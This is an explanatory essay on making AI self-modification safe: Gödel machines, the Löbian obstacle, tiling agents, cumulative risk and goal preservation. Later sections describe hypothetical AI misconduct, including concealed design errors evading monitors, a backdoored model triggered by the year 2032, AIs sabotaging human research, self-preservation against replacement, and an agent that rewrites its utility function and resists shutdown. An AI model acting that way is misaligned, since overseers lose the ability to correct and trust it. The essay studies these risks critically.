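# Making self-modification safer when full proof is out of reach

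## What is self-modification, and why can its safety not simply be proved?

Self-modification is a change that a computer system makes to itself. The system may change its code, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), learning rule, prompts (the written instructions given to a language model), tools or goals. Recursive self-improvement is a series of such changes in which improved versions of the system make or choose the later improvements.

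Engineers replace software every day, usually without serious trouble, because someone outside the software checks the new version and can restore the old one. A system that rewrites itself may also rewrite the part that does the checking. It may lose abilities, safeguards or its original goal, and the damaged version then judges the next change. The strictest remedy is to forbid any change until the system has proved mathematically that the change is safe. In practice nobody can supply the description of the world that such a proof needs, and even with a perfect description, a theorem of logic rules out the most natural kind of proof.

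A warehouse robot uses a planning module, a program that turns a list of orders into routes through the aisles, and the robot may replace this module. The planner also decides what the robot does in idle hours, which can include writing a better planner, so replacing it can affect later replacements too. The planner now in use is the incumbent, and the proposed replacement is the candidate. A gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects the candidate, such as a proof checker, a week of trial runs or a foreman's inspection. The successor is the system that exists after the change. The term also covers a second robot that the first one builds from scratch, because both cases raise the same question of whether to rely on the result. A false acceptance happens when the gate accepts a candidate that fails the gate's own standard.

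### What "safe" can mean

People may mean different things by a "safe" change, and proving that a change is safe in one sense does not prove that it is safe in the others.

Safety may mean that performance does not fall. The robot's true score, which is how well it achieves the goal its owners intended, should be at least as high with the new planner as with the old. The gate can usually use only a measured score, which is how well the planner does on the gate's test. Even this modest requirement needs to be more precise, because "at least as high" could refer to the average day or the worst one.

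They may mean that the goal survives. Suppose the old planner picked routes that bring customers the right goods quickly, and the new one picks routes that produce the most scans at the packing desk. The robot is no less capable, but it now pursues a different goal, and its score goes up if the test counts scans. A candidate can also keep the goal but pursue it badly.

Or they may mean that nothing catastrophic happens. A planner that saves a second on every route by taking corners blind will improve average performance for months before it hits someone. Theorists call a state or a change a trap if the loss it causes can never be recovered. Erasing the only copy of the old planner might be a trap too, if the new one is broken.

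### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the best-known version of the demand for proof. The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. A Gödel machine is a theoretical design that runs a problem solver and a proof searcher side by side. The solver deals with the world and need not be any good at first, while the searcher looks for proofs that justify rewriting the software. In the warehouse, the solver would be the planner and everything else that controls the robot.

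The searcher starts from axioms, statements that it may use without proof. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory from one clock tick to the next. Others describe the initial software, including the searcher itself, which is not circular because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program. Others state the rules of arithmetic and probability, the rewards and penalties for events, and what the designers know about the environment. Another group defines the utility function, a formula for success, which is typically the expected total reward from the present to the end of the machine's life, taking into account the computing time used.

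The searcher tries to build proofs from these axioms. It runs short programs that write proofs, and gives each program a share of time that depends on its prior probability, with longer shares in each new round. This avoids listing all possible proofs in order of length, which would take time exponential in the size of the proof. If some fast proof-writing program exists, the searcher will succeed within a constant multiple of that program's running time. The constant is one divided by the program's prior probability, and in Schmidhuber's example it grows exponentially with the length of the program, so it may be very large. The programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record an observed fact about the machine's memory, so they cannot add an invalid step.

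The gate is a single kind of theorem. In words:

utility if the machine switches to the new program at time t > utility if it does not switch at time t

Once the searcher has proved a statement of this form, the machine checks that time t has not passed and then hands control to the new program, which may overwrite anything, including the searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the utility of not switching, which means the old software keeps running and searching for proofs. That utility includes the value of every better rewrite the old software might find later, so a proof that switching wins is a proof that switching now beats waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls an accepted change globally optimal, relative to the utility function, the axioms and the searcher with which the machine began. The left-hand side, the utility of switching, includes the effects of all the later changes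 the new program will make, so a first rewrite that led to ruinous later ones would fail the test. The paper also describes a looser test that uses "≥" in place of ">" and accepts any change that provably makes nothing worse.

The machine's guarantee covers some meanings of "safe" better than others. Performance, measured as expected utility, does not fall. The goal may change only if the change is better by the existing goal, which rules out a candidate whose only merit is a new utility function that assigns it enormous rewards. The machine takes catastrophe into account only through its utility function. If that function is an expected reward, the machine can accept a small chance of disaster whenever the ordinary gains outweigh it. A designer who dislikes that can instead write a utility function based on the worst case.

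A Gödel machine can use proofs in an uncertain world, contrary to a common complaint. Its axioms may describe the environment as a set of possible probability distributions, and the theorem then concerns expected values. Schmidhuber also sketches a version in which the hardware itself is unreliable and every theorem holds only with some probability. The proof does not have to compute the two utilities, only show which is larger. For example, doubling the speed of a routine in the searcher is worth the brief time the change takes, whatever the exact utilities are.

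The first practical difficulty is getting the model. For the robot, somebody would have to write axioms about floors, forklifts and people, and those axioms would have to be true. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that they are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict each other, which isn't enough to make the robot safe. An axiom that nobody enters aisle seven after six o'clock could be consistent with the others and still be false. Even with a flawless proof that relies on it, the robot could drive round the corner at full speed into a cleaner.

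Someone, or the machine itself, must also find the proof. Schmidhuber grants that the machine must ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove within its time and memory, and that some improvements have no proof. He answers that humans are no better off where no proof exists. This is a weak defence of the machine, because people routinely accept changes on the strength of tests and experience, without proof, and are often right. A gate's power is the probability that it accepts a good candidate. A gate that requires proof will rarely accept a bad candidate if its axioms are true, but its power may be close to zero for anything as complicated as a planner in a real building. No automatic gate can accept all safe programs and reject all unsafe ones, so a gate that accepts no unsafe programs must reject some safe ones. Schmidhuber's paper ends without settling which useful theorems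 a builder should include as axioms so that the machine need not prove them from scratch.

### The Löbian obstacle

Even if the axioms were true and the search were quick, a difficulty would remain, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. The paper grew out of workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. It concerns agents that approve the construction of other agents much like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Tiling has since become the general name for the property of choosing to leave behind successors of one's own kind.

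Let the robot reason in a formal theory T, a set of axioms with rules of inference. T includes ordinary arithmetic. The robot's rule of conduct is strict: it performs an action only after T has yielded a proof that the action is safe. The candidate successor has a better planner and follows the same rule, with the same theory T. This ought to be the easy case. By reading the candidate's code, the incumbent can establish:

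(1) If the successor performs action b, then T proves "b is safe".

Before it may switch, however, it needs:

(2) If the successor performs action b, then b is safe.

To get from the first statement to the second it has to show:

(3) If T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.

Anyone who believes in T will accept (3), but the incumbent has to prove it inside T, where Löb's theorem applies. The logician Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. For any theory T of this kind and any statement A, if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T already proves A.

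The proof uses Gödel's method of self-reference to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then A". Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, because checking a finished proof is mechanical and T can carry out the check. T therefore proves A. This reasoning can be carried out inside T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves A". The theorem assumes that T also proves "if T proves A, then A". Together, these statements imply "if T proves L, then A", which is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By the same mechanical check, T proves that it proves L, and therefore proves A.

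For the robot, this means that T can prove statement (3) for a particular action only if T already proves that action safe. The incumbent would have to prove in advance that everything the successor might ever do is safe, and if it could do that, it would hardly need the successor. Fallenstein and Soares treat this difficulty as central in *Vingean Reflection*. The initial agent has to reason reliably about future versions that may be far more intelligent than it is, but an agent that could work out each of their choices beforehand would already be as capable as they are.

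Proving (3) for all actions at once does not solve the problem. Suppose T did so, and that T can show one of those actions, such as driving into a wall, to be unsafe. T would then prove that it contains no proof of "driving into the wall is safe". A contradictory theory proves everything, so T would be proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot do that. An agent that could prove (3) for all actions would therefore be reasoning in a contradictory theory, in which every action is provably safe. This is called the Löbian obstacle. A consistent formal reasoner cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so it cannot, in the obvious way, approve a successor that uses the same reasoning.

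The Löbian obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, although its gate does not include statement (3). Many changes cause no difficulty. If a candidate differs only in how it drives the wheels, a proof can compare the two versions directly. The difficulty arises when the candidate contains a slightly altered proof searcher, such as one that tries proofs in a better order. To show that this is an improvement, the machine has to show that the rewrites the altered searcher will later accept are useful, but it can easily establish only that the searcher will have found proofs of their usefulness. Schmidhuber correctly remarks that a proof about one change covers all the later changes. Such a proof must therefore also show that the later changes are useful, and the Löbian obstacle suggests that it will often be out of reach.

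Simply building in the missing confidence can cause a different failure. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines agents that treat their own future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, naive designs fail in one of two ways. Some cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites. Others can, but they put off an important task for ever, which the paper calls the procrastination paradox. For example, the robot has a cracked wheel, and its goal is that somebody replaces the wheel some day. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will take no step without a proof that the wheel gets replaced. It relies on that proof, concludes that the wheel will get replaced, and does nothing. Every later version reasons in the same way, so nobody ever replaces the wheel, even though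 each step of the reasoning looks sound.

### Why a weaker successor is no solution

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving that whatever it proves is true, but a stronger theory can prove this about a weaker one. This suggests using a sequence of theories. Let T₀ be some basic theory, and let each Tₖ₊₁ contain everything in Tₖ together with the assumption that whatever Tₖ proves is true. A robot that reasons in T₁₀ can prove statement (3) for a successor that reasons in T₉, so it can approve the change without paradox. That successor can then approve one that reasons in T₈. Each change moves the robot down one level, so after ten changes it reasons in T₀ and can approve no further successor of this kind.

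Starting with a higher theory, however high, only delays the point at which the robot's successors run out of theories. Logicians can extend the sequence beyond all the finite levels by adding a theory that justifies trust in every Tₖ, and then further theories above that one. A robot that starts with one of these theories must still choose a specific lower one for its successor. The levels are labeled by infinite ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

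The robot also loses the ability to prove things as it moves down the ladder. Each theory can prove things that the one below cannot, including the consistency of the one below. A sequence of changes meant to make the robot cleverer would therefore leave it able to prove less and less, which is not self-improvement even if the planner gets faster at every step.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways round the obstacle. In their abstract, they claim a technical success but concede that the underlying puzzles are only partly addressed. Weaver, a mathematician who took up the problem in the same year, describes their two constructions of an infinite series of agents. In both, each agent can prove that it is right to activate the next, and the strength of the agents' theories never drops below a fixed level. He calls the constructions clever and says they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he suspects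 is unavoidable as the problem is posed.

### Partial repairs

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with a simpler case. An agent builds an assistant that only proves theorems, using the same formal theory as the agent. The agent may take a certain action once it has established a statement A. If the assistant reports that it has found a proof of A, the agent strictly learns only that A is provable, and Löb's theorem keeps it from inferring A. The agent must get the proof and check it line by line, even though the check is certain to succeed.

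The first idea is to relax the rule, so that "A is provable" permits whatever A permits. This deals with the assistant, but there are two other cases where the agent clearly should act and the relaxed rule doesn't allow it. The agent might prove "either A holds or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Or it might prove that each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, and still be unable to prove that A(n) holds for every n.

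Weaver's solution adds a new notion to the theory, "assertible", which means having a perfect rational justification. One may always infer "A is assertible" from A, but there is no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". The law of excluded middle, which says that a statement is either true or false, is also dropped wherever assertibility is involved. Restoring either principle would bring back a contradiction. With these restrictions, the enlarged theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, which Löb's theorem does not rule out. The rule of conduct then becomes that if A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it as well. This rule covers both the assistant and the awkward cases. It is also harmless for statements of arithmetic, because if the original theory proves only truths, the enlarged one never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible.

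It does not cover a successor that acts on its own. In that case the incumbent has to endorse in advance every judgement the successor will make, and the old difficulty returns. Weaver's practical suggestion is to let the second agent only prove theorems while the first keeps the power to act. For a self-modifying system, this limits which parts of its code it may rewrite. The robot could replace its planner any number of times, provided that the planner only outputs proposed routes with proofs attached, and that a fixed part of the software, which the planner cannot alter, decides whether the robot moves. The arrangement is sound and easy to understand, but the fixed part never improves, and the robot can do only what that part can approve. The arrangement also doesn't make true axioms for a warehouse any easier to write.

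For those who insist on a successor that acts, Weaver offers a stranger construction. Each agent in the series may act only if it can show that the goal is assertibly assertible, and so on, to a depth κ, where each agent's depth is one greater than the next agent's. Each agent can then prove that it may activate its successor. Ordinary whole numbers cannot go down by one for ever, so the κ's are instead symbols with no definite value, whose use merely never leads to a contradiction in the theory. The first can be pictured as some very large unspecified number. The mathematics works, but it is harder to say what a robot's owner learns from a proof that the goal is assertible to an unspecified depth.

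More recently, *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) changed what has to be proved. In its puzzle, a program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. The designer wants it to take the chocolate, to accept a wide range of successors, and never to begin a chain of successors in which one refuses the chocolate. Taking the chocolate stands for whatever safety property the designer cares about.

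The obvious program accepts Y if T proves that Y is good, where "good" means that every program in every chain of accepted successors starting from Y takes the chocolate. This program is good if T proves only truths, but it cannot accept a copy of itself, because T would have to prove that, for every Y, if T proves Y good then Y is good. If Y refuses the chocolate, T would have to prove that it never proves the false statement that Y is good. By Löb's theorem, no consistent T can prove this.

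Payor changes the definition of "good". A program is good in the new sense if it takes the chocolate and if, for each successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is also good in the new sense. The new program accepts Y when T proves that Y is good in this sense. It accepts itself, because the condition on its successors is now that whenever T proves Y good, T proves Y good, which is trivially true. The argument does not require T to prove that its own proofs are sound. The current program shows only that each successor will have its own safety proof when its turn comes, which is enough under the new definition. The new program accepts the old one and everything the old one accepted.

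The result still depends on trusting T. A safety proof for each successor guarantees that each successor takes the chocolate only if what T proves is true. The program no longer has to believe this, but the people who chose T do. Perhaps the belief belongs with them, since they had to choose some theory anyway. The fix is also fragile, as Payor acknowledges. Suppose a program accepts Y on slightly indirect evidence, when T proves that a proof of Y's goodness exists. To approve this program, the gate would need to show that whenever a proof of a proof exists, the proof itself exists. This is statement (3) in another form, so the gate rejects a program that most people would consider sensible. Payor does not claim that the trick is new, and someone had posted it under the name Giles about thirteen years earlier. Payor regards it as a lucky feature of this particular problem and thinks a better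 theory of self-knowledge should produce it without hand-tailoring.

For people who build real systems, Löb's theorem is probably less of a day-to-day worry than the lack of a model. Programmers do prove useful facts about programs, and the theorem does not stop them from proving that a given route planner never exceeds a speed limit. It becomes an obstacle when the successor is itself a reasoner that will act on its own proofs, as in recursive self-improvement. Even then, the repairs show that some forms of approval are possible. But none of them helps when nobody can put a planner's behaviour in a real building into axioms, which is the case for nearly every useful planner.

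One way to ask for less is to give up certainty. The obstacle in this form applies to agents that must prove their actions right. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches first tiling results for such agents. A reader commenting on Payor's post proposed that the gate accept a proof that each successor stays safe with a probability close to one. The permitted risk would shrink with each change, so that the probability of staying safe through the whole sequence also stays close to one. The total risk allowed over the sequence is an error budget. Payor replied that the proposal still needs a reason to think the distribution is sensible about the questions on which safety depends. A gate that works from evidence has to supply that reason using only the data,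 computing time and human attention that a working system can spare.

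## How certain must a system be before it changes itself?

A gate that relies on evidence will sometimes accept a bad candidate. If the robot replaces its planner only once, a 1% chance of a bad mistake may be tolerable. The argument for near-certainty is that the risk accumulates when the robot replaces its planner many times.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each change goes badly wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Then n changes in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

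| Number of changes | All succeed if p = 1% | All succeed if p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% (about 1 in 23,000) | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

For small p, the chance of getting through n changes without a failure is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so it depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of failures. A gate that is a hundred times more reliable therefore allows about a hundred times as many changes at the same overall risk. To have a 99% chance of getting through a million changes, the robot would need a p of about one in a hundred million.

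These figures matter only for traps, which are changes that nobody can undo. A change that damages the robot's goals or its gate can be a trap, because the damaged robot may not try to restore the old planner.

The post announcing *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* uses this reasoning to explain the purpose of proofs. They are meant to keep each change from adding a significant "conditionally independent component" to the total probability of catastrophe. The post does not claim that absolute safety is achievable.

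### What independence assumes

Failures are independent if learning that the first nine changes went well doesn't change your estimate of the risk in the tenth. They are conditionally independent if this holds once you know the facts all the changes share, such as whether the gate works. The risk that remains after accounting for those facts arises anew with each change, and it accumulates as in the table.

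Changes are more likely to all succeed when they share a risk than when their risks are independent. Suppose the foreman tests every new planner on the same track. There is a 1% chance that the track has a defect that lets through a thousand bad planners in a row, and a 99% chance that the track is sound and all thousand planners are good. Each change still has a 1% chance of failing, but the chance that all thousand succeed is now 99%, compared with 1 in 23,000 in the table.

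Proof is attractive because all the theorems share one risk, that the designers chose false axioms at the start, instead of each adding a new one. If the axioms are true, the thousandth theorem is as reliable as the first. The post adds that early self-modification happens inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough for such reasoning. It makes the claim only for certain kinds of change at certain stages of development. Its example is code that affects how the system represents or interprets its goals, and it argues that average scores on a set of test problems are unsuitable for such code.

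In the discussion under the post, a critic objected that statistics can also give lasting guarantees, and suggested using a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. Suppose engineers could measure the robot's soundness on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means permanent disaster, and could choose changes so that its expected soundness never fell. If it started at 0.98, the average could stay that high only if at least 98% of the possible histories remained above 0. The robot would therefore have at least a 98% chance of never reaching 0, however many changes it made. Another participant replied that this mostly restates the goal, since it doesn't show how to find such a measure or such changes.

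Yudkowsky asked what test could show a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ without 10¹⁰⁰ trials. He added that even that many trials would help only if their conditions matched those the system would later meet. The critic answered that far fewer samples can give enormous confidence in some statements, such as that two averages differ by at most 0.01. He said that if a problem had no structure for statistics to exploit, nobody could prove anything about it either. Yudkowsky said he would accept any statistical technique that gave a conditionally independent failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per change, provided its assumptions were true, but he doubted that they would be.

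Yudkowsky gave 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as a figure he would gladly accept, and neither side claimed to have reached it. It is far stricter than the arithmetic requires, because a risk of 10⁻²⁰ per change adds up to only about 10⁻¹¹ after a billion changes. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that a theorem prover on present hardware fails much more often than once in 10¹⁰⁰ runs. Yudkowsky's stronger point is his doubt about whether the assumptions are true, but that doubt applies to axioms about a warehouse as much as to samples from one.

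Making each change less risky than the last, as the comment on Payor's post proposed, would also keep the total risk down. If the first change has a 1% chance of failing, the second 0.1%, the third 0.01% and so on, the total stays below 2%. But the gate then has to become ten times more reliable with each change. A system that is growing more capable might manage this for a while, if its candidates don't become harder to check just as quickly.

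### Weighing a successor like any other outcome

Paul Christiano, who helped refine the tiling paper at a MIRI workshop, doubts that self-modification needs a special standard of certainty. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital, he imagines an agent A that has our preferences and estimates every quantity at least as well as we do. A is deciding whether to create an agent B, which could be a new machine or a later version of A. A can estimate how good the world would be with B in it, as it would any other quantity. If A's estimates are not predictably too high or too low, it will give B's existence the right weight, just as it would for a bridge or a vaccine. A doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is sound, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

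The argument is valid, but it assumes a great deal. One assumption is that A is calibrated, so that, for example, the things it calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten. A long record can confirm this for common events but not for those A calls one-in-a-million, and the changes that matter most here are in that group. The requirement is also hard to state precisely. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* proposes that a method for estimating mathematical quantities from arguments should be unable to predict its own errors. The group's earlier search for a satisfactory method of this kind left the question open.

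The other assumption, that A shares our values, must also cover our attitude to gambling. Suppose each change has a 99% chance of raising the robot's output by 30% and a 1% chance of destroying the robot, and that A values output in proportion to its amount. Each change then multiplies the expected output by 0.99 × 1.3, or about 1.29, so A accepts it. After a thousand such changes, A has almost certainly destroyed the robot, even though all its estimates were correct. Owners who would refuse these gambles don't share A's values, so the example doesn't refute Christiano. But it shows that an agent makes the right trade-offs "by construction" only if its builders have matched its values very closely to ours, including our attitude to gambling.

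He also thinks that far fewer changes matter than the "billions" sometimes mentioned. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, which is more than 13. By then the AI would be so much better at designing AI that it would have made the original safety work obsolete. On this view the relevant row of the table is the first, or something a little below it. That makes the required reliability much easier to reach, but the risk still adds up. At 1% per change, ten changes bring a total risk of almost 10% and fifty bring about 39%, which is a lot if the failure is permanent. Keeping the total to 1% over ten changes requires a p of about 0.1%. Changes also continue after the tenth, so later versions have to be good enough to handle the later risks, as the falling series of probabilities assumed.

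One objection is that a 30% improvement consists of thousands of small edits, each of which could fail. Christiano replies that a system can save up its edits and release them together, which slows it by less than 25%. Even if the whole improvement had been available from the start, the waiting system would be working at 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have reached. He adds that ordinary software also contains many small features but is not overwhelmingly likely to fail, because failures in related changes are highly correlated.

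Packaging reduces the number of decisions the gate makes, but not the number of edits. If a package held a thousand edits, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal error, it would contain at least one such error 63% of the time. Packaging reduces this risk only when testing the package as a whole reveals the errors. Christiano relies on failures being correlated across changes, but he also says that an unexpected situation is unlikely to defeat several supervisory systems at once, which requires the supervisors' failures to be largely uncorrelated. Both could be true, but if the same AI designed all the supervisors, or they were trained on the same data, they may well share flaws.

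If a careful developer demands a lot of confidence before letting its system change itself, less careful competitors might overtake it while letting their own systems' values change. This is a reason to work on the problem early. Christiano answers that people can delegate the work to AI, because an AI that reasons at a human level can also judge whether systems are reliable, and build reliable ones, at a human level. He guesses that doing the work in advance doesn't save people much time. Delegation is reasonable if the first AI already has the right goals and there is time to let it work. A race could remove that time, and an AI with slightly wrong goals would do the work slightly wrong, perhaps without anyone noticing.

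He points out that people don't take it as an axiom that their own beliefs are true. They trust themselves as far as their record justifies, and treat their own judgement like a wise colleague's, as strong evidence that new facts can outweigh. He expects an effective AI to acquire sound rules of reasoning in the same way, by keeping those that lead to correct predictions, even if its designers left some out. This is plausible for beliefs about the world, because a bad rule eventually leads to a wrong prediction. But checking predictions doesn't correct goals. A robot that wants scans when its owners want deliveries can predict everything in the warehouse perfectly and never find a reason to change what it wants.

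### Errors that do not show

Christiano worries most about a design error that conceals itself, presumably because the resulting AI has a motive to conceal it. He thinks such errors are easier to avoid than bugs in general, because most bugs just break things, while this kind would have to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended and subtly change what it optimises. Designers can also choose designs that are far from any competent deceiver, so that a mistake produces something useless or obviously bad. Earlier versions can monitor later ones, and even the decision about when to deceive must come from some calculation that a monitor could inspect. Hostile attackers make software bugs far more dangerous by hunting for the rare cases that trigger them, but he sees no such attacker in AI design.

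The best reply is that a wrong goal need not change behaviour until circumstances change. As long as the robot scans each parcel once on its way to a customer, a planner that maximises scans chooses the same routes as one that maximises deliveries, without any malfunction or deception. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent was trained to open chests with keys and was rewarded only for the chests. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key helped it earn reward. When the researchers put the agent in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. A monitor looking for plans to deceive would have missed this problem because the agent had no such plans.

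When a gate rejects candidates with visible faults, the bad candidates that pass are mostly ones whose faults the test doesn't show. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Before then, random trials won't reveal the failure, however many there are, unless some of them imitate that year. A failure that is extremely rare under test conditions can become common when conditions change, so a low measured rate may be a poor guide to later risk. Hilton thinks examining the inside of the model is more promising than sampling its outputs, but the experiments he describes used small language models with one to four layers.

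The chest experiment supports Christiano in one respect, because the researchers found the error once they thought of the right environment. Ordinary testing can catch wrong goals if someone thinks of a situation where they would lead to different behaviour from the right ones. A system that recognises tests and has a reason to pass them is harder to catch. Near-certainty therefore seems too strict a requirement for a faster routing routine that cannot affect the goals or the gate. For a change that can affect either, a good record on everyday work is weak evidence, and it seems fair to demand stronger evidence even if the sequence has only ten changes.

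### Would a capable AI decline to improve itself?

A well-calibrated agent might estimate the value of a successor and decide against building it. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this would be the usual result. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), which he first circulated as a working paper in May 2023, he argues that people's reasons to be wary of an AI more capable than themselves apply equally to an AI thinking of building one. He uses words such as "fear" and "want" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

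An AI may fail to pass on its goal to a successor if it copies the formula that its designers used to reward it. Suppose the formula rewards a system for the paper clips it makes itself. A successor with a copy would be rewarded only for its own clips and would compete with the original for steel. Sharing a single reward would remove this conflict, but the successor could still learn a different goal from the same formula. An AI trained to make paper clips may have come to value bending metal, which was how it earned its reward. A more capable successor might discover casting and come to value that instead. The successor would be an improvement by the original formula but a disaster by the first AI's actual goal. The first AI can't copy its actual goal either, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody, including the AI, knows how to read.

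Salib argues that whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor, which means giving it the AI's own goals. If the AI recognises the risk first, it waits until it can align a successor, and he rates the danger to people as low. If it can align a successor before it recognises the risk, it never has a reason to pause, and he rates the danger as high. He rates the danger as moderate if the AI improves itself first, then recognises the risk and stops until it can align a successor.

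He expects AIs to recognize the risk before they can improve on the best AI or solve alignment, because recognizing it is easiest. Most people can follow the argument, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment is easy, the dangerous orderings of these three abilities become more likely, but people would probably solve it soon too. He also thinks that a few AIs that recognize the risk could coordinate to avoid an arms race, for instance by showing one another their code, and might even sabotage human research to stop people from building something stronger. This would slow progress, but AIs that secretly corrupt their owners' data should not be considered a safety measure.

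Commenters on a shorter version of the paper objected that many improvements create no rival. An AI could get faster processors, learn more about the world, train narrow tools, or run copies of itself that it deletes after each task. Salib agrees that some improvements carry less risk, but doubts that they would transform an AI's abilities as much as more aggressive changes. But by Christiano's arithmetic, ten modest gains of 30% already compound to a 13-fold improvement. One commenter added that safe improvements might make the AI clever enough to check the riskier ones. Another suggested making incremental changes and keeping backups in case one went wrong. Salib answered that a successor whose goals had shifted would not want to go back, but this is a good answer only if the successor controls the backups.

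An AI might also see the risk and take it anyway, as Salib says people are doing now. If it expects its owners to replace it next month, it may prefer a successor that shares most of its goals to one that shares none. Events since he wrote have not tested his prediction directly. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's research team using coding agents heavily, in a year when AI systems that help train their successors became a common topic. But Salib's prediction concerns systems that act on their own goals, not narrow tools that people use to improve AI, and present coding agents fit neither description well. He reported that GPT-4 could already explain the risk an AI faces from its successor, yet more capable systems now help with AI research when people ask them to.

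Even if Salib is right about the pause, it protects people only while it lasts. The AI is waiting until it can give a successor its own goals, which may not be the goals people meant it to have. Salib hopes people will be first to solve the alignment problem, which is about as hard for them as for the AI. If the AI solves it first, it can keep improving itself while preserving its mistaken goal at every step.

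## Will an agent that judges changes by its present goals keep those goals?

Salib's cautious AI refuses to build a successor with a different goal because that successor would do badly when judged by the AI's own goal. If every self-modifying system reasoned this way, each would reject harmful changes to its goal without needing a gate to block them.

Suppose the warehouse robot's goal is to deliver orders quickly, and a technician offers it an update that would make it maximise scans instead. The robot predicts that after the update it would scan the same parcels repeatedly while customers waited. It declines because its present goal favours quick delivery and gives scans no weight, even though the updated robot would rate the repeated scanning highly.

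Schmidhuber made this point about the Gödel machine, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro extended it to almost all advanced AI systems. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) lists goal protection among several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a page on his website, gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

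The same page describes some exceptions. A very poor system might let a marketer pay it to promote his products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. An agent might also make itself always honour contracts so that others will deal with it. In each case the agent changes its goal because it expects the change to serve the old goal better than the alternatives would. Anyone who can credibly threaten to shut the system down may therefore be able to get its goal changed.

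The argument works only if the agent has a definite goal. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions. Until a system has done that, it may have no single goal by which to judge a change, and clarifying its goals could alter what it pursues.

### Three ways to value the future

Whether the argument works depends on how the agent calculates the value of its future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it fails for two ways of calculating that value.

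In their model, the agent acts at each step and then observes the result. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far, and a utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores, but first multiplies each one by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a score of 1 counts as 0.9 when it is one step away and 0.81 when it is two steps away. A score of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

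The researchers allow for self-modification by giving every action a second part. In the policy modification model, this part specifies the policy that the agent will follow from the next step. In the utility modification model, it specifies the next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal under that function. The researchers deliberately exaggerate the abilities of real systems by letting the agent make any change at any step. They judge its performance by its original utility function, which they assume captures what the designers wanted.

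Ordinary learning doesn't count as modification here, because a policy already specifies how to respond to every possible history. An agent that improves its estimates with experience is still following the same policy.

Everitt and colleagues then compare three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will hold at that time. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its present policy would continue, whatever changes it made. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how the modified agent would behave.

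Suppose the robot's original goal scores an hour of deliveries at 0.8, because some orders are late, and an idle hour at 0. The robot can either deliver for an hour and keep this goal, or deliver for an hour and replace it with "always satisfied", which scores every hour at 1. With the new goal it has no reason to work, so assume it stands idle from then on. If it keeps the original goal, it goes on delivering.

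| Kind of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Keeps |

The hedonistic robot rewrites its goals because it predicts that doing so will give it a perfect score for ever. Everitt and colleagues prove that this rewrite is always among the best options for a hedonistic agent, since no plan can do better than scoring 1 at every step. Better foresight would not prevent the rewrite, because the robot could know that it was about to stop delivering and still give that future a perfect score. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep receiving that score, and might be hard to shut down.

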